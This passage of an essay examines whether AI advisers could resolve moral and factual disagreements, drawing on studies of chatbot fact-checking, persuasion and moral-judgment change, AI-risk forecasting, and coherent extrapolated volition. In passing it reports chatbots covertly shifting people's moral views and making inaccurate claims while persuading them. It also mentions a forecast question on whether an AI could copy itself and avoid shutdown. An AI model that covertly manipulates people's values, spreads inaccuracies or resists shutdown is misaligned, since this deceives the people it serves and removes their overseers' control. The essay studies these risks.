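The largest group of conflicts was about causes in two debates and forecasts in the third, and was never about values. If factual beliefs include beliefs about causes and forecasts, as Ruth and Daniel's do, about 85% of the root conflicts were factual in the extinction debate, 93% in the jobs debate and 60% in the relationships debate.

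Those percentages are shares of conflicts, and a single conflict over values can keep a dispute going. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. The models traced the two men's disagreement to two causal roots and two evaluative ones. The causal roots were whether the gains will spread widely and whether the labour market will correct itself. One of the evaluative roots was whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action if it harms many. An adviser who settled both causal questions would leave the evaluative ones unresolved. In the relationships debate, evaluative conflicts average 30% of a pair's roots, so at least 30% of the pairs must contain one.

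### Whether the method misses values

People often don't state the values they take for granted, so a study of what they said might mistake silence for agreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models also recovered unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the evaluative premises they found. They also point to a separate project that brought opposing experts together for weeks and likewise traced their disagreement to causes and forecasts.

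The first answer helps less than it seems to. Koçak and colleagues write that LeCun and Yampolskiy do not differ in values, since both consider human extinction unacceptable. Both surely do, but the models did not extract any evaluative premise, stated or unstated, from either man's argument. Their shared view of extinction also doesn't show how large a risk of it each man would accept for AI's benefits. Ruth and Daniel differed in this way over speed limiters, and a model looking for incompatible claims would probably have missed it.

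Experts can also disagree about facts without saying so. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes an AI companion, said that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said in another episode that he preferred real human interaction. The models classed all the conflicts between the two as evaluative, and Koçak and colleagues note that Huberman does not contest Kuyda's measurements. But he was talking about dating apps, and nobody had asked him about her figures.

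The models looked for hidden premises by assuming that a guest's argument was coherent and inferring what it needed. This method will tend to supply ordinary premises, which could make a guest with unusual values look like everyone else. One guest argued that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a disease, because the AI might go on to do something interesting. If the guest had not stated that value, a model would have been unlikely to infer it. Agreement between two models does little to rule out this error, since both may supply the same conventional premise.

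Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the summaries. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the models' classifications of the conflicts, which produced the headline result. When the models identified the same conflict, they agreed on its type in 83% to 87% of cases, but some of the labels are doubtful. For example, Mark Zuckerberg looks forward to working with AI systems as members of a team, while the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls AI that captures people's intimacy a psychological and social weapon of mass destruction. The models classed this conflict as factual, but Harari's phrase, like "cruel", condemns as well as describes. The true share of value conflicts may therefore be higher than the table shows.

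Even a perfect count for these guests might not apply to other moral disputes. Most of them came to discuss technology, and about 69% of all their premises were factual or causal. Almost everyone opposes human extinction, so the debate about AI risk resembles Friedman's picture of the minimum wage, in which both sides want the same thing but predict different results. Disputes over what murderers deserve or whether an embryo is a person do not start from such a shared aim. The relationships debate is closer to those disputes, because people disagree about what a good relationship is. In that debate, 40% of the roots were evaluative or definitional, but this figure is shaky because it comes from only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

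### An attempt to find out what would change people's minds

The project that Koçak and colleagues cite in their defence was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 22 people in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy for at least a million years.

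Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. The two sides debated online and in video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

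| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
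| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, but not all of that was due to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. The remaining gap is hard to attribute to misunderstanding, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report a similar result from an earlier and larger tournament. Specialists and superforecasters discussed existential risks for four months, with incentives to be persuasive, but neither side moved the other much.

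The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by roughly 5%.

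This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates she might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each is. If a sceptic sees a one-in-five chance of learning something that would raise her forecast to 1%, her forecast should already be at least 0.2%. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore cannot expect to move far. The two sides would also learn most from different evidence, the concerned participants from progress in making AI safe and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

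None of this is strong evidence that the AI debate is free of moral conflict. The participants were arguing about a probability, and differences in values would rarely show until they discussed what to do about the risk. The two camps may be closer on policy than their forecasts suggest. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If the sceptic's opponents agreed, the two sides could settle on a policy while still disagreeing about the forecast. Conversely, two people who both put the risk at 5% could disagree about whether to halt AI research.

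Adversarial collaborations on other topics have had more success in changing minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. One of them said that joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held. Nobody can yet test predictions about 2100 in a joint study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists as an open question whether people who disagreed as strongly about another topic would have converged as little.

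### Recorded facts, causal claims and forecasts

The facts in a moral dispute can be of three kinds, and an adviser has a much better chance of settling some than others. Recorded facts are about what has already happened and left evidence, such as how many people Texas executed last year, and an adviser can look these up. Causal claims are about the difference one thing makes to another, so they depend partly on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. Forecasts are about what has not happened yet.

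The podcast guests seldom disagreed about recorded facts. Even including doubtful cases such as Harari's, factual conflicts made up only 7% to 19% of the roots of their disagreements, although factual claims made up more than a third of the premises. Members of the public often get recorded facts wrong, such as the number of immigrants in their country. An adviser with a good reference library could therefore correct many ordinary people but do little to settle a disagreement between two experts.

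More capable advisers could settle some causal claims. To test whether AI companions reduce loneliness, researchers could give them to a random selection of lonely people and compare those people with the rest. But no such experiment could safely establish whether humans can control a superintelligence.

People can eventually check forecasts against what happened. In the earlier tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. But the concerned and sceptical participants were forecasting events up to 2100, and being right about a mathematics contest doesn't show who is right about extinction. The outcome also depends on what governments decide, and their decisions may depend on the forecasts. An adviser might do better to estimate the risk separately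 for each policy that Ruth and Daniel are considering.

Two excellent advisers with the same evidence could still give different forecasts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a result proved by the mathematician Robert Aumann: perfectly rational agents must assign the same probability to an event if they started from the same probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate and knows that the other is rational. This result may not apply to the advisers, because it is doubtful that they would start from the same probabilities.

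Suppose Ruth's adviser starts by giving an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and Daniel's gives it 25%. Both then learn of a test result that they agree is four times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Each multiplies its odds by four. Ruth's adviser goes from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4%, and Daniel's goes from 1:3 to 4:3, or about 57%. Neither adviser has made a mistake, and they agree on how strong the evidence is, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 24 percentage points to 53. A long run of similar results would eventually bring their estimates together, but humanity may not get that many warnings.

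The participants in the collaboration had different starting points of this kind. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both observations are sound, and an adviser could confirm them, but no record shows which is the better guide to AI. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types do not include a separate one for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. They classed several of these disagreements as evaluative, although disputes about evidence are not about what is morally good or how much it matters.

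An adviser could also decline to give a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. It compares the problem to rolling a die that has stars on at least one side and at most four, so the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Two advisers might agree on that range and still give different numbers if Ruth and Daniel insisted on a best guess.

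A company that built both advisers could make them agree by giving them the same starting point. Today's chatbots may already agree on many claims that people can check, but no one can yet check a forecast for 2100. If both advisers gave 4%, Ruth and Daniel would have to ask whether the agreement came from the evidence or from the company.

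## Chatbots that check facts and change moral judgments

Millions of people already ask chatbots whether a claim is true, so researchers can study how AI advisers work in practice. Ruth and Daniel trust their advisers, which agree on every fact, but today's chatbots sometimes disagree, and people trust some more than others.

### How often chatbots agree

On the social network X, anyone can ask whether a post is true by tagging Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, or Perplexity, an AI search engine. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1,671,841 such requests made in English between February and September 2025. Most were about politics, economics and current events.

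When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other false. In the remaining third, their ratings differed less sharply.

Renault and his co-authors also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, but the humans agreed with one another only 64% of the time. Many of the posts must have been hard to rate, presumably because people tend to ask about new or disputed claims. The two bots would probably agree far more often about recorded facts, such as how many people Texas executed last year.

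Some of the disagreement may also come from how companies set up their bots. The versions of Grok offered directly to software developers agreed with the human fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Bots also have trouble with breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) described Grok's difficulties in June 2025, when fake footage of strikes and recycled war images were spreading on X.

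DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Models without web search or special reasoning abilities scored about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 means matching PolitiFact every time. Web search helped moderately. One model reached 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, but the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the model mainly had to find the right verdict and repeat it. The scale is also demanding, since calling a "mostly true" claim "true" counts as an error.

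Those models date from early 2025 or before. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a more recent test of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, though both had to consult fact-checking sites where possible. The left-leaning bot failed to label 9% to 12% of headlines correctly, and the right-leaning bot failed on 9% to 20%, depending on the experiment and on whether the headlines were true. Calling a headline true or false is easier than using PolitiFact's six-point scale, so these results don't show exactly how much the models have improved.

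Error rates matter because agreement between two advisers is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose that Ruth's and Daniel's advisers each mislabel 10% of headlines. If their errors are unrelated, the advisers will disagree about 18% of headlines, and Ruth and Daniel can tell from each disagreement that something is wrong. If both advisers make the same errors, they will never disagree, and Ruth and Daniel will have no sign that 10% of the labels are wrong.

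### Who asks which chatbot, and who believes it

On X, people who ask Grok to check a post are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. But both bots are more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it comes from a Republican-leaning account, so Republicans who prefer Grok are not entirely avoiding unwelcome answers.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

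He, Horne and Nevo used their two bots to study the effect of an adviser visibly taking a side. Participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, checked them with a bot and rated them again. In the first experiment, 412 Americans used one bot for four headlines and the other bot for the rest. In the second, 293 Americans chose a bot after seeing examples of its sources, such as Mother Jones for the left-leaning bot and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale.

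| What the bot said | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A true headline was true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| A false headline was false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| A true headline was false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| A false headline was true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When people could choose a bot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. But in the first experiment, where everyone used both, people mostly believed the other side's bot too. The main exception was that trust in true headlines favouring the other party rose less when people thought the bot's politics were far from their own. Ruth might therefore be slow to accept an unwelcome truth from an adviser she associates with Daniel's side.

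People also believed the bots when the bots were wrong. Wrongly labelling a true headline "false" lowered people's trust in it by about as much as correctly labelling it "true" raised it. In an older experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, a chatbot identified 90% of false headlines but did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. This was partly because it mislabelled some true headlines as false, and people then believed those headlines less.

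He and colleagues paid people to use the bots and measured trust immediately afterwards, so their results may exaggerate how much people would listen to the bots at home. Also, no participant saw both bots check the same headline. If Ruth and Daniel found that their bots gave contradictory answers, each might trust the one they had chosen.

### Changing policy views with facts

Correcting a single figure about immigration or inequality rarely changes people's policy views, but a longer conversation with a chatbot can. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 language models. The researchers told the model which position to defend. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to the model for about nine minutes on average,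 and then rated their agreement again.

The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards that position, and 15.2 points if they had initially disagreed with it. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

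Hackenburg and his co-authors also gave the models different strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Appealing to the listener's own moral values, a technique called moral reframing, worked less well than the basic instruction. Adapting the conversation to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

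This suggests that many policy views depend on factual beliefs. But a chatbot that produces 20 statistics in nine minutes sounds well informed, and people may instead be deferring to it without remembering or believing any particular statistic. The researchers measured changes in opinion, so their results don't show which claims people accepted.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell when models concentrated on facts, from 78% to 62% for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. With that combination, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

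The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. A model that has to keep producing new claims probably runs out of good ones. An honest adviser might therefore persuade people almost as well, but people who can't spot the errors won't prefer it to a dishonest one.

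In a companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in real elections. They randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect lasted over a month. Pro-Trump and pro-Harris bots both moved the opposing candidate's voters towards their own candidate.

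Persuading people with facts is therefore different from settling the facts. The chatbots in both studies selected claims to support a conclusion. Suppose one chatbot tells Ruth only about the deaths that speed limiters would prevent, and another tells Daniel only about the drivers they would inconvenience. Even if every claim were true, Ruth and Daniel would end up disagreeing more. Argyle similarly argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, that the better argument should win in an ideal democracy, but that this requires people to have reliable information about many positions.

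To learn what an adviser could achieve, researchers would have to give both sides the same balanced, accurate conversation and measure whether their policy views moved closer together. This is worth trying because the persuasion experiments show that a few minutes of factual discussion can change views that a single statistic does not.

### Changing moral judgments without new facts

A chatbot can change people's answers even in the trolley case, where an adviser has no facts to add. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 young and 74 older people in Japan whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five, either by switching the trolley to another track or by pushing a man off a footbridge. Everyone then read aloud an argument by ChatGPT against their answer and answered again. 32% reversed their judgment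 in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case.

People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it. General trust in AI made no significant difference. Tamura and his co-authors did not include a group that read human arguments or a group that simply answered twice, so some of the reversals may have had little to do with AI. They also did not check whether the changes lasted.

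The arguments probably did not bring the participants closer together. At first, 27% thought pushing the man was appropriate. If people on both sides changed their minds at the same rate, that share would have risen to about 44%, leaving the group more evenly divided.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) followed 53 people in Hong Kong over time. Participants judged eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each one, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the wrongs, the chatbot secretly tried to change their judgment, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral subject, such as whether the person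 preferred dogs or cats.

The table shows average ratings from the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgment | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgment | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Talked about something else | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The gap between the high and low ratings shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3, and no one had reported any new facts about the manager or the other wrongdoers. Some of this narrowing could have happened without the chatbot, because unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again. The average ratings from the neutral conversations would not show this effect, because they combined high and low starting ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but their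 sample is small. The conversations had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

The chatbot may also have changed some of the participants' factual beliefs. The scenario is only one sentence long, so they had to imagine the rest, and the chatbot could have suggested, for example, that the manager's relative was going through a difficult time.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether a chatbot can change the principles behind people's judgments. They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned as a utilitarian. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, the participants discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks later, they judged them a third time, without help.

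In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the best overall outcome, and in the other half it would not, so each person can get two separate scores. Suppose someone rejects the harmful act in 90% of the cases where it does not produce the best outcome and in 60% of the cases where it does. Her utilitarian score is the difference, 0.3, which measures how much the outcome affects her answers. Her rule-based score is 0.6 divided by 1 − 0.3, or about 0.86, which estimates how often she rejects harm when the outcome does not decide her answer.

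Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule-based score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The rule-based difference had shrunk by about two-fifths and the utilitarian difference by about a quarter, though Lyu and his co-authors describe this as slight decay.

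In Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, 274 Americans also gave their views on 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination, compulsory organ donation and greater freedom to have an abortion. The chatbots had discussed the dilemmas but not the policies. People who talked to the rule-based chatbot had higher rule-based scores, which predicted less willingness to vote for each policy. This analysis assumes that the change in scores caused the change in policy views, but the experiment did not test that separately. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry more about breaking moral rules are more reluctant to approve anything new.

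The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on policy views. Lyu and his co-authors had expected this, because a utilitarian judges a policy by what she thinks it will do. The chatbot had made people care more about outcomes, but to judge compulsory organ donation, for example, they would still need to know whether it would save many lives.

### Two ways to reach the same vote

Ruth and Daniel's dispute over speed limiters shows why this kind of agreement differs from agreement reached by settling the facts. Both know that the law would prevent 80 deaths a year, but Ruth considers the lost liberty as bad as 30 deaths and Daniel considers it as bad as 90, so she supports the law and he opposes it. If a chatbot persuaded Daniel to lower his figure to 70, both would support the law, but another chatbot could instead have led both to oppose it by persuading Ruth to raise her figure to 85.

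The facts are the same in both cases, so the result depends on what someone told the chatbot to argue. If the advisers had instead corrected a mistake about the number of deaths, the result would have depended on what the limiters actually do. A survey of Ruth and Daniel's votes would show the same agreement either way, but only the correction would leave their values unchanged. A chatbot that changes people's values is no longer an adviser in the sense used so far.

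That does not make every change of this kind bad. A good argument might show Daniel how his love of driving affects other people, which he may never have thought about. He would have more reason to trust his new view if he knew what the chatbot was trying to do and had heard the best case for his old one. Teng's participants had neither advantage. They found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets, which suggests they did not notice its influence, although no one seems to have asked them directly.

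### Whether chatbots are restoring shared knowledge

Some writers think chatbots are already making disagreement less severe. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted influence away from experts and that chatbots are shifting it back. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him calling language models "a technocratising force". According to the news site Hvylya, Williams builds on Dylan Matthews's argument that chatbots bring people's sense of reality closer together. On this view, social media rewards division, while AI companies design chatbots to give accurate and balanced answers.

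In the Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how popular chatbots steer political conversations. All of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards views closer to those of experts. Even Grok, which on average guided conversations towards the centre-right, moderated the views of people further to the right. In a passage that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* quotes, Burn-Murdoch compares TikTok to the printing press, because both gave a voice to people outside the elite, and suggests that chatbots may be more like radio and television.

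The fact-checking experiments support this view too. Chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate, and people usually accepted corrections from a bot with the opposite politics. Social media offers few sources that both parties consult and believe.

However, Burn-Murdoch's analysis is about the direction of conversations and does not show that people's views have become more moderate. It also covers chatbots only as companies now configure them. The persuasion experiments show that the same technology can push people either way, and He and colleagues gave one model two different political slants using only instructions and a list of websites. If Republicans mostly use one chatbot and Democrats another, each party might become more moderate without the two agreeing.

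Chatbots can influence people even when nobody asks them for a view. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes research in which an AI system's writing suggestions nudged people's opinions, even if they ignored them. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, says few people realise this is happening.

Chatbots may also displace other ways of checking facts. On X, users can add corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. Indicator reports that in the three months after Grok arrived on X, fewer people wrote, rated or requested these notes than expected from the earlier trend. If that continues, a company's chatbot could replace a system in which many users take part.

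Experts' opinions also reflect their values, not just their knowledge. An economist can estimate how a higher minimum wage would affect employment, but she has no special authority on how many lost jobs would be too many to accept in exchange for higher pay. A chatbot that moved Ruth and Daniel towards the typical economist's view of the minimum wage might correct their factual beliefs but also replace their values. The hopeful view is therefore most convincing for claims that people can check, and less convincing for policies, where agreeing with experts partly means sharing their values.

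### A chatbot for practising disagreement

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have tried to design a chatbot that helps people with deep moral disagreements without trying to end them. They point out that some earlier tools counted movement towards the middle of a scale as success. Someone whose view on immigration moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered it, or she may be tired of arguing or too willing to trust the machine. When two coherent sets of values conflict, there may be no reason to expect the right answer to lie in the middle.

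Their alternative, a prototype called CONSIDER, follows John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argued that people should engage with an opposing view because it may be right, because it may contain part of the truth, and because even a wrong view helps them understand their own. None of these benefits requires the two sides to agree. CONSIDER is meant to help people understand what they value and where exactly they differ from their opponents.

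A conversation with CONSIDER has five stages. Suppose Daniel wants to discuss immigration.

1. He chooses a specific question, because people may not engage with an abstract one.
2. A chatbot asks what he believes, why he believes it and how strongly. It writes a summary, which he can correct.
3. A separate AI system uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees with him, including that person's main values and the commitments they would never give up.
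4. Another chatbot argues with him from that profile. It asks questions as well as making arguments, and tries to work out whether he and his imagined opponent differ over facts or over values.
5. Other AI systems analyse the conversation. They show him where the two sides agreed, how far he admitted uncertainty, and how much he relied on values such as fairness or autonomy.

The profile keeps the imagined opponent consistent. Without it, a chatbot inclined to please Daniel might gradually start agreeing with him, or simply say the opposite of whatever he said.

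The fourth stage is the most useful for Ruth and Daniel because it could show them which of their disagreements an adviser might settle. However, CONSIDER cannot look up evidence, so it could identify a factual dispute but not resolve it. It would have to pass the question to a system that can search for evidence, and that system might make the same mistakes as other fact-checking chatbots.

Hohnen-Ford and his co-authors list several risks that came out of a February 2026 seminar where 16 experts tried the prototype. People might come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with each other. They might treat the conversation as a contest, or find it distressing. The chatbot might offer only a narrow range of opposing views. It might also gradually replace Daniel's way of thinking with its own by putting his values into words for him.

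The researchers also worry that challenging people's values could make people hold them more firmly. The experiments on moral judgments suggest that leading people to change their values may be at least as serious a problem. In its fourth stage, CONSIDER does something close to what Tamura's ChatGPT arguments did, and about a third of Tamura's participants changed sides. A tool meant only to clarify Daniel's values might therefore change them. Letting him correct the summary of his views gives him some protection, but only before the argument starts. Asking him to restate his values a few weeks later would help show whether any change had lasted.

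Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER works. Hohnen-Ford and his co-authors want to find out whether using it helps people better understand their own position and the opposing one, and whether practice makes them more willing to discuss such subjects with others.

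## Superintelligent advisers and long reflection

Suppose Ruth's and Daniel's advisers became far more intelligent than any human. They could supply every fact, point out every error of reasoning, and help Ruth and Daniel reflect for as long as they liked, while leaving the choice of values to them. If Ruth and Daniel also overcame their biases, any remaining disagreement would be radical, because both would be fully informed and would have reasoned well. Philosophers imagined judges in roughly this position long before anyone expected to build such advisers.

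### Firth's ideal observer

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine them all, including how each person affected would feel. It is also consistent, has no stake in the outcome, feels no passion for or against particular people, and is otherwise a normal human being. Kawall (2013) explains that philosophers choose such traits to remove the common causes of bad moral judgment, including false beliefs, missing information, inconsistency and bias in one's own favour. Kawall notes that Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi, took the same approach in his early work.

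Advisers could give Daniel the facts and help him be consistent, but they could not make him impartial without changing what he cares about. He may value the freedom to drive fast partly because he has a long commute, and an ideal observer would give his commute no more weight than anyone else's.

Even ideal observers might react differently. If one would approve of the speed limiters and another would disapprove, then on Firth's definition the limiters are neither right nor wrong. *Ideal disagreement* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, adds that such a disagreement would matter even if it were only imaginary. By contrast, a conflicting reading from a second thermometer is a reason to doubt the first only if the second reading is real. Firth's theory still makes sense of ordinary disputes, according to *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022).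 When Ruth and Daniel argue about the limiters, both are making claims about how the same observers would react, so they contradict each other.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used a similar idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) to say what a superintelligence should do. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's volition is to have box B, since he would ask for it if he knew the facts.

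Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that they would then agree. Only the first of these conditions is about facts. In one of his examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because Fred wishes he hated less, and if he did, the killing would horrify him.

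Yudkowsky did not assume that everyone's extrapolated wishes would agree. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made, he wanted the AI to leave the options open. Where wishes conflict, a strong and clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. The AI would also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. For example, if our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand, Yudkowsky thought this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down or call a programmer. Later in the same essay, he decided that his rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the AI's first instructions, because requiring compromise could make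 the programmers' mistakes hard to undo.

His later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on the website Arbital, is simpler. He says the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave the rest alone. Nearly everyone would want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, so it should prevent that. People would probably not agree about pizza toppings, so it should let them choose their own.

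This works for pizza, because Ruth and Daniel can each eat what they like, but less well for a law that applies to both of them. If they still disagreed about the speed limiters and the AI left the matter alone, there would be no limiters, which is what Daniel wants. On abortion, one side thinks that letting people decide for themselves allows them to kill a person.

Yudkowsky also admitted that the result could be bad. If 80% of people were selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to deny the other 20% a say. He would not prevent this with a built-in list of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", someone who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off but could not change the outcome.

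Yudkowsky's AI would not be an adviser. He thought it would harm people by arguing with them, or even by showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophy. People could therefore live under a policy based on their extrapolated wishes and still disagree about it. He also thought it quite unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to find.

Arbital offers a more modest hope, that people can agree on a procedure before they know its result. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to settle the question by experiment. Ruth and Daniel might similarly agree to let an AI act on whatever their extrapolated wishes have in common. But each might agree only because they expect to win, and Arbital concedes that such an agreement is easier to reach before the AI has answered.

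### Two people who agree about health and wealth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans may be bad at philosophy, speculating that "our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do it at all. If so, the long deadlock between utilitarians and Kantians is weak evidence about what better thinkers would conclude. But better thinkers would agree only if mistakes cause the disagreement.

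The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss whether AI could resolve moral disagreement in their essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world. They begin by granting that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different effects on society. Other disagreements, they write, come from errors of reasoning that people would recognise once someone pointed them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to be good at correcting both kinds of mistake, to reason about ethics better than any human, and to find arguments that no human would have thought of.

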